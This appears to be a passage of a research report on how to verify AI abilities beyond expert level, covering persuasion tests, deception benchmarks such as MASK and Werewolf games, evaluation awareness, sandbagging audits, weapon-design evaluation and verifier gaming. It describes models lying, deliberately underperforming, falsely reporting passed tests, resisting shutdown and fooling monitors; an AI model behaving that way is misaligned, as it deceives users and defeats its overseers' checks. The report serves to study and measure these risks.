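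Evaluators could also extend the scale by restricting models as this AI was restricted, lowering the word limit until a model only ties with the debaters. A model that ties at 30 words per message would be a more efficient persuader than one that needs 55, and this comparison would remain useful even after both had beaten every human without restrictions.

Comparing two models directly is expensive if they are similarly persuasive. In the 2025 experiments, the newer GPT-4o had an effect of 11.76 points and GPT-4.5 had 10.51. Without adjusting for starting opinions, an experiment designed to detect a gap of this size would need about 6,300 people per group and about £35,000 in participants' pay. That is more than 20 times as many people as it takes to show that AI beats a professional canvasser.

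## How can a successful deception be graded?

A persuasion experiment can show that people changed their minds, but not that anyone deceived them. Fact-checking the models' claims showed how many were wrong, but it didn't distinguish lies from mistakes.

*Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (Smith, Chughtai and Nanda, Google DeepMind, 2025) defines strategic deception as systematically trying to cause a false belief in someone else to bring about some outcome. This definition also covers failed attempts. To grade a deception as successful, an evaluator has to know what is true, what the model took to be true and what the target came to believe.

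Suppose a used-car seller says the engine is sound. If the engine is cracked and the seller knows it, the statement is a lie, and it works only if the buyer believes it. If the seller doesn't know about the crack, the same statement is a mistake. If the seller wrongly thinks the engine is cracked, a buyer who believes the seller ends up with a true belief, even though the seller tried to deceive them.

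| Fact | How an evaluator can find it out | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| What is true | Decide it in advance | Almost nothing |
| What the target believes | Ask for an answer, a vote or a bet | A few minutes of a person's time, or much less if the target is a model |
| What the model took to be true | Infer it from what the model says and does in other situations | Cheap to attempt, hard to confirm |

### Planting the secret

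An evaluator can grade a deception by choosing the fact the model must lie about, so that the truth is already known. For example, the evaluator could put a red or a blue ball in a box, tell only the model which colour it is, and instruct the model to get an interviewer to bet on the wrong colour. After a five-minute conversation, the interviewer places a bet, and a program checks whether it matches the ball's colour.

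An interviewer who guessed would be wrong half the time, so one wrong bet doesn't show that the model deceived them. But guessing would produce 17 or more wrong bets in 20 interviews only about once in 800 times. An interviewer who knew that the model always lied could bet against it, so the evaluator should tell the model to be helpful in a random half of the interviews. Comparing the two halves shows how much the attempts to mislead changed the bets.

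Social deduction games use the same idea on a larger scale. In Mafia, also known as Werewolf, a few players secretly belong to the mafia. Everyone talks and votes out one player each day, and the mafia eliminates another each night. The software assigns the roles, so the evaluator knows who is hiding something.

Kao, Vats and Davis (2026), in *Hidden in Plain Text*, had GPT-4o agents play 35 games of Mafia, each with two mafia members among ten players. GPT-4-Turbo read the transcripts without the roles and named two suspects per game. It did the same for 28 games between people. It named at least one mafia member in 52% of the model games and 59% of the human games, and Kao and colleagues conclude that the models deceived better than people.

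This is weak evidence. Scoring each game after each day of play produced 111 transcripts of model games and 87 of human games. Even if all of these were independent, a gap this large would arise by chance more than a third of the time. Some human games also had fewer players, so random guesses would have found a mafia member in 40% of the human games, compared with 38% of the model games. The human players were online crowdworkers who wrote about six words per message, compared with 110 for the models, so they were not expert liars. The deception was also aimed at the other players rather than GPT-4-Turbo, and the players' votes are better evidence of what they believed.

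Kao and colleagues treat everything a mafia member says as a lie. Cui, Yang and colleagues (2026) reject that assumption in *Tells of a Lying Machine*, a study of 150 games of Chinese Werewolf between 12 models. A player's role doesn't show whether a given statement is false, because a wolf may state facts and a villager may be wrong. Five models acting as judges read single statements and decided whether the speaker was a wolf or a villager. They were right 61% to 70% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing, but this measures how well they identified roles rather than how well they detected lies.

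An evaluator can therefore use a game to grade whether a player kept its role hidden, but not to grade each statement the player made. Grading whether the role stayed hidden still requires a comparison, because a quiet player may survive without deceiving anyone. The evaluator can check whether the other players vote out mafia members less often than they vote out innocent players who behave similarly.

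The choice of answer key also matters. *Beyond Survival* (Song, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scores models by how well their choices in Werewolf match the winning side's strategies, and about half of the models score below 0.50. If the key comes from human winners, a stronger move that they missed would count as an error, a problem that grading by votes or wins avoids.

### Separating lies from mistakes

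MASK, a benchmark from the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI, tries to establish what a model believes before deciding whether it lied. Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *The MASK Benchmark*, define a lie as a statement that differs from the speaker's belief, made so that the listener will accept it as true. The test has about 1,500 examples, each built around a checkable claim, such as whether the US poverty rate in 2020 was above 5%. It works as follows:

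1. The model gets a prompt that gives it a reason to lie, for instance a request to write a press statement for someone who would benefit from a false figure.
2. In separate conversations, the model answers neutral questions about the same fact three times. For yes-or-no claims it also answers two indirect questions.
3. Another model reads all the answers and records which version of the claim each one supports.
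4. A program compares the statement under pressure with the belief, and the belief with the truth. If the neutral answers are inconsistent, the model counts as having no belief.

The poverty rate was in fact 11.4%, so the possible results are:

| Model's belief | Statement under pressure | Is the belief accurate? | Is the statement a lie? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above 5% | Above 5% | Yes | No |
| Above 5% | Not above 5% | Yes | Yes |
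| Not above 5% | Not above 5% | No | No |
| Not above 5% | Above 5% | No | Yes |

An ordinary fact-check would get the last two rows wrong, marking a model as deceptive when it was honestly mistaken and as honest when it tried to lie but happened to tell the truth.

Ren and colleagues tested 30 models in early 2025. Among the ten best-known, the share of examples that produced a lie ranged from 27% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 63% for Grok 2. Models trained with more computing power had more accurate beliefs but tended to be less honest. Those models are now old, but the pattern shows why a truthfulness score can't be used to measure honesty.

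Human labels on 150 examples matched MASK's automatic verdicts 86.4% of the time. That agreement is high enough to distinguish lying rates of 27% and 63%, but not to establish that a model lied in a particular case. MASK counts only explicit false statements, so it misses deception by omission. Its scenarios supply a motive to deceive, but it doesn't check whether the model had that motive. It also has no audience whose beliefs could change, so it can measure how often models lie but not how well they deceive.

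### Is the model really deceiving anyone?

To validate deception detectors, Smith and colleagues need individual transcripts that they can confidently label as deceptive or honest. They argue that existing tests don't provide such transcripts.

One difficulty is that models readily play roles. In a MASK example, the model is a secret agent guarding classified documents under the White House, and the President asks whether the documents are safe after a possible breach. Gemini 2.5 Pro replied that they were, but it also described its own rigid posture and unwavering gaze, as a novelist would. MASK would label the answer dishonest, but the model may have been writing fiction for a reader who knew it was fiction. Smith and colleagues asked four Google models about the scenarios, and three rated most groups of MASK prompts much less plausible than prompts from real software. Gemini often guessed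 that an AI safety researcher had written the MASK prompts.

A prompt can also change what a model believes. Smith and colleagues told Gemini that it was Qwen, another company's model, and then had great difficulty getting Gemini to drop the claim. If Gemini had come to treat the claim as true, repeating it wasn't a lie. This is a problem for MASK's method, because a neutral question in a separate conversation may reveal a belief that the model doesn't hold in the scenario. Ren and colleagues tried to prevent this problem by excluding prompts that present new evidence.

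Misleading behaviour can also be a habit. A dog may whine at the door as if it needs the toilet, then go and play in the garden. It has misled its owner, but it may only have learned that whining gets the door opened. Similarly, researchers can train a model to give wrong answers to anyone called Alice, and it will do so without any plan for what Alice should believe.

Evaluators can test whether a model lies out of habit by changing what the target of the lie knows. In the test with the ball, they could tell the model that the interviewer has already looked in the box. A model that lies to mislead should then change its approach, while one that lies out of habit probably would not. This adds only a few more runs, though the model might treat the new information as part of a role.

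A model's actions can also provide better evidence of its beliefs than its answers do. If a coding agent runs a test, receives a failure message and reports that the test passed, the log shows what information it had. Smith and colleagues think such agents may be better subjects than chatbots, but they warn that an agent's false report could still be a habit from training. A model's written reasoning sometimes reveals that it intends to mislead. The absence of such a statement doesn't rule out deception, since models don't write down everything that affects their answers.

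These doubts about roleplay matter much less for a test of ability than for a claim that the model would deceive someone without being told to. If a model makes 17 of 20 interviewers lose their bets, it can deceive people, whether or not it was playing a part.

### What researchers learned from chimpanzees

In the 1970s, several research teams believed they had taught apes to use sign language. Herb Terrace, who ran one of the projects, later studied recordings of his chimpanzee, Nim, and found that the trainers had been unconsciously prompting the right signs. *Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute, 2025) argues that research on AI "scheming", the covert pursuit of goals that people didn't intend, repeats some of the same mistakes. According to the paper, many claims rest on anecdotes, studies often lack control conditions, nobody has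 clearly set out what would count as evidence, and researchers describe results in language that assumes the AI has intentions.

Some studies give a model conflicting goals and report that it sometimes resists being shut down. Summerfield and colleagues suggest replacing the shutdown scenario with a mundane one, in which the model must recommend one dessert but learns that another is better. If it wavers just as often, the resistance to shutdown may show only that models respond inconsistently to contradictory instructions. They make a similar point about an early study of deliberate underperformance, in which researchers told models to answer dangerous questions wrongly. The models did so, but one would also expect this from a model that follows instructions.

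The criticism is fair, but tests that use a planted secret can avoid much of it. The evaluator states in advance what counts as success, compares randomly assigned honest and deceptive conditions, and reports how often the deception worked instead of publishing the most alarming transcript. The evaluator can also tell the model to deceive if the test is meant to show whether it can. Summerfield and colleagues themselves distinguish ability from tendency, and they accept that models can deceive when told to.

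Tests with planted secrets can't show how often a model would deceive in ordinary use. The evaluator would need realistic situations without hints, and the results would depend on which situations they chose. I would not dismiss every contrived scenario, though. Real users also write prompts with conflicting goals, and a model that responds by misleading someone can do harm regardless of why it does so.

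### A better liar than any human

People are poor judges of lies, which makes it hard to show that a liar is superhuman. Bond and DePaulo's *Accuracy of deception judgments* (2006) combined results from 24,483 people who tried to distinguish lies from truths without special aids or training. On average, they were right 54% of the time, correctly identifying 47% of the lies and 61% of the truths.

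Now imagine a perfect liar, whose lies look exactly like truths. Judges would call 39% of those lies deceptive, just as they do with truths. With equal numbers of lies and truths, their overall accuracy would fall from 54% to 50%. The formula used for persuasion experiments can be adapted to two rates, p₁ and p₂, with n as the number of judgements needed in each group:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

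This gives:

| What the evaluator counts | Average human liar | Perfect liar | Judgements per group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct verdicts on lies and truths | 54% | 50% | about 2,400 |
| Lies caught | 47% | 39% | about 600 |

Counting only the lies is much more efficient, because verdicts on truthful statements don't measure how well someone lies. It also keeps the score from depending on what share of the statements are lies. If nine out of ten statements were lies, the same judges would be right only 48% of the time, even though their skill and the liars' skill had not changed.

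Either way, the comparison is with an average liar. An expert human liar would be closer to 39%, and detecting the remaining gap might take many thousands of judgements.

A model could beat the perfect liar by seeming more honest than people who tell the truth. Science News' *Lie defectives* reports a later finding by Bond and DePaulo that people more often believe liars who seem credible than truth-tellers who don't. If judges caught only 20% of a model's lies, about 45 judgements per group would be enough to show that it lies better than an average human. To claim that it lies better than the best humans, an evaluator would still have to compare it with very credible human liars.

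Above that level, evaluators need stronger judges. Suppose judges who could check records and question other witnesses caught 90% of the best human liars' lies but only 60% of a model's. About 30 judgements per group would be enough to detect that difference. The test could have several stages, each with a judge who has more evidence or more time than the last. A stage would be above expert level if no human liar could reliably deceive its judge.

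Training judges to watch more closely may not help. *Why do lie-catchers fail?* (2011) sets out two explanations for poor lie detection: people rely on the wrong signs, or liars give few useful ones. If liars give few useful signs, judges need other evidence. Cui and colleagues found only faint differences in wording. When they gave models a wolf's identity but told them to speak like villagers, the models used only about one extra expression of certainty in every 600 words.

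An AI judge could do the questioning cheaply, and an evaluator who planted the secrets could measure exactly how often the judge was wrong. But as with an AI defender in a cyber range, the evaluator would have to show that success in deceiving the judge predicts success in deceiving people.

### When the evaluator is the target

In all these tests, the evaluator watches someone else being deceived, but a model can also deceive the evaluator by failing on purpose. A pass still shows ability, but a low score may not mean the model lacks it. This problem affects tests in every domain. It is worst in deception tests because models that are good at deception are also better able to fail convincingly, so a low score is least reassuring for the models that evaluators should worry about most.

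To fail tests selectively, a model has to recognise them. Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deceptive behaviour, and OpenAI reported in September 2025 that the rate at which a model said it was being tested rose from 2% to 20.6% in one experimental training run. Newer figures show that such remarks are an unreliable measure. Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues (2026), in *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, cite these results from the UK AI Security Institute:

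| | Claude Opus 4.5 | Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Identified a test when asked afterwards | 12.5% | 45.5% |
| Mentioned being tested without being asked | 11.0% | 2.3% |

The newer model seems to have recognised far fewer tests when judged only by its unprompted remarks, but nearly four times as many when judged by its answers to the direct question. However, asking the question can make a model suspicious when it wasn't before.

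Looking inside the model doesn't yet solve this. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, 2026) reports an internal signal in six open models that partly separated test prompts from real conversations but barely predicted when the models would say they were being tested. Donnelly and colleagues trained a model to print a specific symbol whenever it recognised a test, without mentioning the test in its reasoning. They tried three kinds of tool for reading the model's internal state, and none reliably predicted when the symbol would appear. OpenAI says that GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol, so evaluators can't assume that monitoring will reveal a deliberate failure.

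Heidari and colleagues also report that an outside evaluator declined to assess one frontier model's alignment because the model mentioned being tested so often. That seems reasonable, but recognising a test doesn't necessarily change the result. *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026) cites earlier work in which only five of 25 models showed a gap of more than 1% in compliance with requests between settings. Anthropic likewise found hints that Claude Opus 4.8 recognised tests, with "only modest behavioral effects".

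Some deliberate failures can be detected from the score alone. On 100 questions with four options each, a model that knew nothing would get about 25 right. A model that got 10 or fewer would almost certainly be avoiding answers it knew, because guessing would produce such a low score only about once in 7,000 times. Clinicians use the same principle to identify patients who fake memory loss. However, a model can escape this check by answering at random. *Below-Chance Blindness* (2026) found that small models told to do badly favoured certain positions in the list of options rather than avoiding the correct answers.

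Evaluators can also plant the deception themselves. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), one team trained five models, some of which underperformed under certain conditions, and another team tried to identify which ones did. Because the first team knew the answer, the researchers could count how often the second was fooled. Changing the prompts didn't reliably restore the hidden ability. Further training on a single correct demonstration of the task did, but it sometimes improved honest models too, so an improvement didn't prove that a model had been hiding an ability.

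That false alarm matters less to an evaluator who only wants to know what the model can do, because the higher score is still the more useful one. The correct demonstration is the harder requirement to meet because no person can write one above expert level, though an evaluator who planted the answer may be able to build one from it.

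## Can a weapon design be checked without building the weapon?

The only complete check of a weapon design is to build the weapon and see what it does. That can't be made as harmless as a test of deception, which can end with a lost bet, or a test of hacking, which can end with the theft of a worthless file.

### Why the direct test is unavailable

The Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, and the Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, ban their member states from developing, producing or stockpiling these weapons. Both treaties require governments to enforce the bans on their own territory, including against companies that test AI. They allow some defensive research, so a few government laboratories can lawfully handle small amounts of known agents, but this exception doesn't let a company make a new weapon to find out whether its model's design works. A nuclear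 test would need material that governments guard closely, and the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China had all stopped explosive testing by the end of 1996.

Even if evaluators had permission to build and test a weapon, an accident could cause the harm they want to prevent, and no ethical experiment could measure the weapon's effect on people. A laboratory might also need months to make and test one design, while a model can write a thousand in a night.

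A successful check would be dangerous in itself. Developers can fix the flaw behind a confirmed software exploit, so that the exploit fails on updated machines, but there is no such quick remedy for a confirmed weapon design. Anyone who stole the test results would also learn which of many candidates to build, which would save them most of the work.

Evaluators therefore use substitutes, listed here from the cheapest to the most expensive:

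| Substitute | Time to check one answer | Soundness | Works above expert level? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question with an answer key | Seconds | High, if the key is right | No |
| Withheld laboratory measurement | Seconds, after a laboratory has done the measuring | High, for that experiment | Yes, for harmless biology |
| Computer prediction for a new design | Seconds to days | Unproven for unfamiliar designs | Not reliably |
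| Building a harmless design | Weeks | High, for that design | Yes |
| Laboratory trial with people | Months | High, for the tasks in the trial | Not if the people are novices |

### Questions with answer keys

The Virology Capabilities Test (VCT), from the biosecurity organisation SecureBio and the Center for AI Safety, covers laboratory methods and troubleshooting but leaves out explicitly hazardous material. Virology experts wrote and reviewed the questions. Each question lists four to ten statements, and the model must select all the correct ones and no others. A program then compares the selection with the answer key.

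Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives results for 13 open models on the VCT and three similar question sets:

| Question set | Questions | Expert comparison score | Best open model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology (VCT, text-only part) | 107 | 21.1% | 56.4% |
| Work with human pathogens | 100 | 31% | 61% |
| Molecular biology | 200 | 33% | 59.3% |
| World-Class Biology | 96 | 14% | 47.9% |

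All 13 models beat the expert score on the pathogen questions, and the weakest got 48.3%.

All-or-nothing scoring makes these results understate what the test-takers know. If every question had seven statements and someone judged each one correctly 80% of the time, they would get 21% of the questions right (0.8^7 ≈ 0.21). At 92% per statement, they would get 56%. A fairly modest difference in accuracy on single statements could therefore explain the gap between the virologists and the best open model.

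World-Class Biology requires written answers instead, so a program can't match them to an answer key. Three language models compare each answer with an expert's explanation and rubric, and the majority decides. All three were also among the 13 models that Reflection AI tested, which is a reason to be cautious about small differences in that row.

Experts score poorly on questions that other experts wrote because each question draws on a narrow speciality. A model can beat every individual virologist by knowing a little more about each speciality than virologists who work outside it. But no question is above expert level, because its author could answer it.

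The VCT is also no longer useful as a warning. Anthropic considers a score notable if it reaches the experts' average, which is 22.1% on the version with images. Claude Mythos Preview had scored 57.4% by April 2026, according to *RSP Evaluations*, a summary of Anthropic's findings. Claude Mythos 5.1 scored 58% in September.

The newest models' scores are too close together to rank the models reliably. When Anthropic updated the software that runs the test, Claude Opus 5's score fell from 59% to 55% and Claude Mythos 5's rose from 56% to 59%, which reversed their order. On 279 questions, a score near 57% has a standard error of about 3 percentage points, so shifts of this size are unsurprising.

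Low scores on these tests were more informative than high scores are now. Transformer's *The way we evaluate AI model safety might be about to break*, written when models were just reaching expert level on such tests, quotes Lawrence Chan of METR as saying that developers implicitly relied on low scores to argue that their models were safe. A model that failed a biology quiz probably couldn't help much with a biological weapon. Now that models pass, developers can no longer make that argument, but a pass doesn't show that a model is dangerous, because the questions don't test whether anyone could carry out the work.

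### Predicting withheld measurements

The protein contest CASP is not the only biological test with withheld measurements. In 2026, Anthropic's system cards, the reports it publishes with new models, included another from the gene-therapy company Dyno Therapeutics. The test uses RNA, a molecule related to DNA, and asks how a sequence's chemical letters affect what it does. It works as follows:

1. The model gets a set of RNA sequences, each with a score from a real experiment. Nobody tells it what the experiment measured.
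2. The model analyses the data and builds a program to predict the score of any sequence.
3. It predicts the scores of further sequences, whose measurements Dyno has withheld.
4. It also designs new sequences that it expects to score as high as possible.

Dyno grades the predictions by their rank correlation with the measurements. It hasn't published the sequences or the goal of the task, so a model can't have memorised the answers.

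The human baseline comes from 57 people Dyno has tested since 2018. Anthropic describes them as coming from the leading edge of the US labour market for machine learning in biology. They were told to spend no more than two or three hours on the task. Each Claude model got two hours of computing time and eight attempts.

Anthropic set two thresholds, the 75th percentile of the human scores and the top human score. On average, Mythos 5.1 passed the first threshold in both prediction and design. Its predictions also beat the 90th percentile, and one of its eight attempts beat the top human score. Anthropic concludes that the model matches the top performers in that labour market.

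That fairly describes a few hours' work. A specialist with a month might do much better, and someone who took the test in 2018 had weaker software than someone who took it in 2026. Luck also affects both sides of the comparison between the best of eight attempts and the best of 57 people. But unlike the VCT, this test could still measure a model that was clearly better than all 57 people.

The precision of the measurements limits how closely any predictor can match them. If two repeated measurements of the same sequences correlate at r, even a perfect predictor can reach a correlation of only about √r with either one. For example, if r is 0.81, the limit is about 0.9.

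Grading the designs is harder than grading the predictions, because Dyno has a withheld measurement for every sequence in its data but none for a sequence that a model has just invented. Someone has to make the new sequence and measure it, or a program has to estimate the result. Anthropic calls the design score "ground-truth function" but doesn't explain which of these Dyno does. If Dyno uses a program, the design score is reliable only if the program's estimates are accurate.

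A second Dyno test uses 1,000 unpublished variants of a virus's protein shell. The virus is harmless and is used in gene therapy to carry genes into cells. The model estimates how likely each variant is to assemble properly. It can submit its predictions only once, so it can't find the answers by trial and error. The score is the chance that the model ranks a randomly chosen working shell above a randomly chosen faulty one. Guessing would score 50%.

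Using its own knowledge, Mythos 5.1 did better than a simple application of ESM-2, a specialised program for analysing proteins. But Anthropic has no human scores for this task, so the result doesn't show whether the model beats experts.

In a related OpenAI test, a model has to distinguish proteins that bind to a target from similar ones that don't. The model gets high-quality structure predictions and confidence scores from other software, so it has to add something to what those tools provide.

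An evaluator could in principle extend the method to dangerous sequences, but a laboratory would have to create them, and the answer key would list changes that make a pathogen more harmful. Evaluators therefore have good reason to keep using harmless molecules, even though the results are weaker evidence of what a model can do with dangerous ones. Anthropic calls success on the RNA task "necessary but insufficient" for designing new biological sequences, and counts it as one piece of evidence on whether a model crosses CB-2, its threshold for help with novel weapons.

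### Designs that exist only in a computer

The best-known claim about AI and chemical weapons rests entirely on computer predictions. *Dual use of artificial-intelligence-powered drug discovery* (Urbina, Lentzos and Invernizzi, 2022) describes how researchers had a drug-discovery program look for toxic molecules instead of avoiding them. In six hours, the program generated tens of thousands of molecules that it predicted would be potent chemical weapons, according to Asimov Press' *AI Offers Poisons, People Make Decisions*. *Six Hours, 40,000 Compounds, and Two Recent Publications on Dual Use* (Suuberg, 2022) puts the number at 40,000.

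The researchers made none of the molecules. King's College London's *Artificial intelligence could be repurposed to create new biochemical weapons* (2022) calls the work a "computational proof", but it proved only that the program could quickly produce a list of molecules predicted to be toxic. Nobody knows how many of them would be as toxic as predicted, or how many a chemist could make.

By the formula for rare successes, very few of the listed molecules could really be that toxic. If one in 10,000 of the molecules a program considers is that toxic, and the program recognises 90% of those but wrongly flags 1% of the others, a list of 40,000 would contain only about 360 toxic molecules. These rates are invented, and the true number could be far higher, but the length of the list doesn't help to determine it.

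von Csefalvay (2022), in *A different shade of grey*, dismissed the idea of AI inventing new chemical weapons as an "unreasonable spectre", and remarked that the world already has enough of them. The remark is a useful reminder that a novel weapon isn't necessarily a bigger threat than an old one. Still, the experiment was a reasonable warning in 2022. It showed that a harmless tool could search for harmful molecules with little extra effort, and that conclusion doesn't depend on how many of the predictions were right.

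Automatic graders for biological designs have similar weaknesses. One SecureBio evaluation tests whether a model can design DNA that would get past the checks that DNA manufacturers run on orders. Anthropic says the automatic scoring may pass designs that wouldn't work in a laboratory and reject some that would. It plans to drop the evaluation from future system cards.

Computer checks are least reliable for novel designs, where evaluators most need them. A program can often judge a design by how closely it resembles something that works in nature. *From prompts to genomes* (2026) points out that this evidence weakens as designs become more novel, which makes real tests more necessary. A model above expert level might produce the kind of unfamiliar designs that existing programs judge least accurately.

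### What happened when researchers built the designs

Researchers can build harmless designs and compare predictions with results. Evo 2, a model that generates DNA sequences, designed a yeast chromosome and some small bacterial genomes, but its developers didn't build or test them, according to McCarty's *AI-Designed Phages*. The first designed genomes that worked were for a smaller target, bacteriophages, which are viruses that infect bacteria and not people.

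In *Generative design of bacteriophages with genome language models*, King, Driscoll and colleagues started from ΦX174, a phage that scientists have studied for decades. An expert quoted in Science Media Centre Spain's *AI designs functional bacteriophages from scratch* says the models generated thousands of genomes and the team tested about 300 in the laboratory. Sixteen produced viable phages. Science News' *AI generated its first working genome* gives the same figures for genomes tested and viable phages.

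In August 2026, Anthropic published a similar test for proteins. Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Mythos Preview designed binders, proteins that attach to a chosen target, and a laboratory then measured whether they did. The success rates in the two projects were:

| Harmless design | Tested | Worked | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phage genomes | about 300 | 16 | about 5% |
| Protein binders | 1,320 | 354 | 27% |

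Only 16 of the 300 phage genomes worked, even though the team had chosen them from a much larger number. An evaluator who accepted all 300 because they looked plausible would have been wrong about most of them, while one who rejected them all because most designs fail would have missed the 16 that worked, including some phages that killed bacteria faster than ΦX174 did. A laboratory test avoids both mistakes, but it requires making every design.

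The binder test also shows that building a model's designs can measure ability above expert level. On one target, 40% of Mythos Preview's designs worked, compared with 3.7% of the designs people had entered in a competition, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude designed working protein binders*. The model's best design also beat the winning entry.

The comparison has limits. In one mode, the models had up to 12,500 hours of computing time on advanced AI chips, probably far more than most competitors had. Anthropic also put the working knowledge needed for such a project in the models' instructions. The models made every design decision, but human experts had supplied the general method.

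Results varied greatly between targets, so a high score on one target is poor evidence about the next. On another target, none of the 90 designs worked. This doesn't show that the models could never succeed there, because even if one design in 30 worked on average, 90 failures in a row would happen about 5% of the time.

A failed test doesn't necessarily mean that the design is bad. The laboratory may have made a mistake while assembling it, or the protein may work under conditions that the test didn't include.

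Anthropic's *Claude accelerates protein design* notes that most recent discoveries by AI have come in fields where checking is fast, as Wei's conjecture would predict, and that checking in the life sciences is more complex and expensive.

### A trial with novices

A working weapon design is of little use to someone who can't build the weapon. To find out whether AI helps with the building, researchers can have people attempt harmless versions of the tasks. This is a randomised experiment, like the persuasion studies, but researchers check the results with a laboratory instrument instead of a questionnaire.

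In the largest such trial, described at the start of this report, AI had no significant effect on novices' laboratory work. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, recruited 153 people, mostly undergraduates, with almost no laboratory experience. Participants worked alone for eight weeks in summer 2025 on five tasks that together model how a laboratory produces a virus from a known genetic sequence. The final product was a harmless virus of the kind used in gene therapy.

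One group of 77 people could use the internet and the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous requests. The other 76 people had only the internet. Everyone got goals but no instructions, and had to work out which materials to ask for.

The grading was sound. Machines counted living cells, read the DNA that participants had assembled and measured how much virus they had produced. The staff who assessed the samples didn't know which group each sample came from. Hong and colleagues lowered the pass mark for virus production after the study, but they didn't yet know who was in which group, so they couldn't have chosen the new mark to favour either one.

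The main measure was how many people completed all three central tasks:

| Result | With AI | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Completed all three central tasks | 4 of 77 (5.2%) | 5 of 76 (6.6%) |
| Completed the cell-growing task | 68.8% | 55.3% |

Neither difference was statistically significant, although the second came close (P = 0.059). The group with AI was also ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the researchers tracked.

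So few people finished that the main result is compatible with very different effects. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of 40.4% with AI and 18.8% without. To use more of the data, they combined all the tasks in one statistical model and estimated that AI made success on a typical task of this kind 1.42 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The effect could therefore be anything from a reduction of about a quarter to more than a doubling, though an improvement is more likely. The researchers chose this analysis after seeing how few people had succeeded, which makes it weaker evidence than the result they had planned to report.

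A larger trial would be expensive. Detecting a doubling from 6.6% to 13.2% would take about 320 people per group, according to the formula used for deception tests, or roughly four times as many as in the actual trial. Participants in that trial spent about 22,600 hours in the laboratory in total. By contrast, a company can run the VCT on a new model the day it finishes training.

The trial was also dated by the time its results appeared, six months after it ended, because OpenAI and Anthropic had each released a new model in its last weeks. Participants didn't have to obtain materials, set up a laboratory or join the tasks into one continuous project, any of which might stop a real novice. On the other hand, they had only four hours of training in using AI, and 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image for a model to examine. People more skilled with the models might have gained more.

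Such trials measure uplift, but they don't test for capabilities above expert level, because a skilled biologist could do all five tasks. Researchers could in principle run a trial in which experts attempt something no expert can do, but most would probably fail with or without AI, and the same shortage of successes would make the result hard to interpret.

### The nuclear exception

Governments judge nuclear weapons without detonating them. The United States carried out more than 1,000 nuclear tests before it stopped in 1992. Since then, its weapons laboratories have used supercomputer simulations and experiments that stop short of a nuclear explosion to decide whether ageing weapons would still work.

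Scientists trust these simulations because they can run them on past tests and compare the output with what the instruments recorded. Without such records, a simulator could look just as convincing, but nobody would know how wrong it was. No public simulator of chemical or biological weapons has a comparable history of full-scale tests to be checked against, and creating that history now would require tests that the treaties forbid.

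The nuclear programs and test data are secret, so an AI company can't use them to grade its models. A government laboratory could run a model's design in a secure building and report only whether it passed. But the laboratory would still have created a verified weapon design, and even a series of passes and failures could help someone improve a design.

The simulator is most reliable for designs that resemble those the laboratories tested. If an AI model proposed a design that no weapons designer had considered, measurements from those tests would be weaker evidence that the simulation was right.

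### Testing parts of a weapon but not the whole

Evaluators can build tests above expert level for some of the skills a weapons designer would use. They can ask a model to predict withheld measurements, or to design harmless proteins and phages that a laboratory then makes and tests.

A weapon works only if all of its necessary parts work together. Suppose there are five such parts and a model gets each one right 80% of the time. If the errors are independent, the model will get all five right only about a third of the time (0.8^5 ≈ 0.33), so an evaluator who sees five scores of 80% might overestimate the danger. But the errors may not be independent, and the tests may leave out a necessary part that nobody thought of.

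Scores on the parts are therefore better for setting an upper limit on how often complete designs would work. If a model succeeds at one necessary part only 10% of the time, its complete designs can't work more than 10% of the time. This limit holds only if the harmless test is as hard as the real task, the model performs as well as it can, and nobody helps it with that part.

Evaluators mostly have to rely on expert opinion to judge a whole plan. Anthropic asked specialists to develop attack scenarios with Mythos 5.1 and rate how much it helped on a scale from 0 to 4. Two of the chemists found it comparable to a knowledgeable expert, while a third gave it 0. The specialists thought most of the scenarios were feasible, but nobody can safely test whether they were right.

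A harmless version of this exercise had a similar problem. Five teams, each with a biologist and an AI specialist, spent 16 hours planning how to protect a crop from an imaginary engineered disease. The graders couldn't reliably tell the plans of plant-disease specialists from those of other biologists. Anthropic takes this as a sign that the model largely closed the gap in expertise, but it could also mean that the graders couldn't see the difference on paper. Growing the crop would help show which explanation is right.

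The other ways of grading a test that no human can solve also fail for a complete weapon. A design can't serve as a certificate, because reading it doesn't prove that the weapon would work. An evaluator could plant a known answer only by starting with a working weapon, and a novel weapon has no measurements to withhold until somebody has tested it. Two models could compete on designs, but nobody could safely determine which design was better.

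Without building the weapon, an evaluator can only search the design for errors. A specialist can spot when a plan relies on a quantity that is wrong by a factor of ten, and Anthropic's reviewers did find errors of that size. An evaluator can therefore show that a particular design would fail. If the reviewers find no error, the design may be sound, or it may have flaws they can't detect. Such flaws become harder to rule out as designs become more advanced than anything the reviewers could produce.

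## What happens when a model optimises against the verifier?

People who build verifiers can overlook their own mistakes, and a model that makes thousands of attempts may find one before they do.

Evaluators usually measure a false-accept rate by running the verifier on a collection of wrong answers, so the result depends on which wrong answers they collect. Write q(x) for the share of wrong attempts that consist of the answer x, and let A(x) be 1 if the verifier accepts x and 0 if it rejects x. The false-accept rate is then:

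f = the sum of q(x) × A(x) over all wrong answers x

Suppose there are a billion possible wrong answers and the verifier accepts only one of them. If a model picks wrong answers at random, f, the share of its wrong answers that the verifier accepts, is one in a billion. If the model finds the wrong answer that passes and keeps submitting it, f is 1, even though the verifier hasn't changed.

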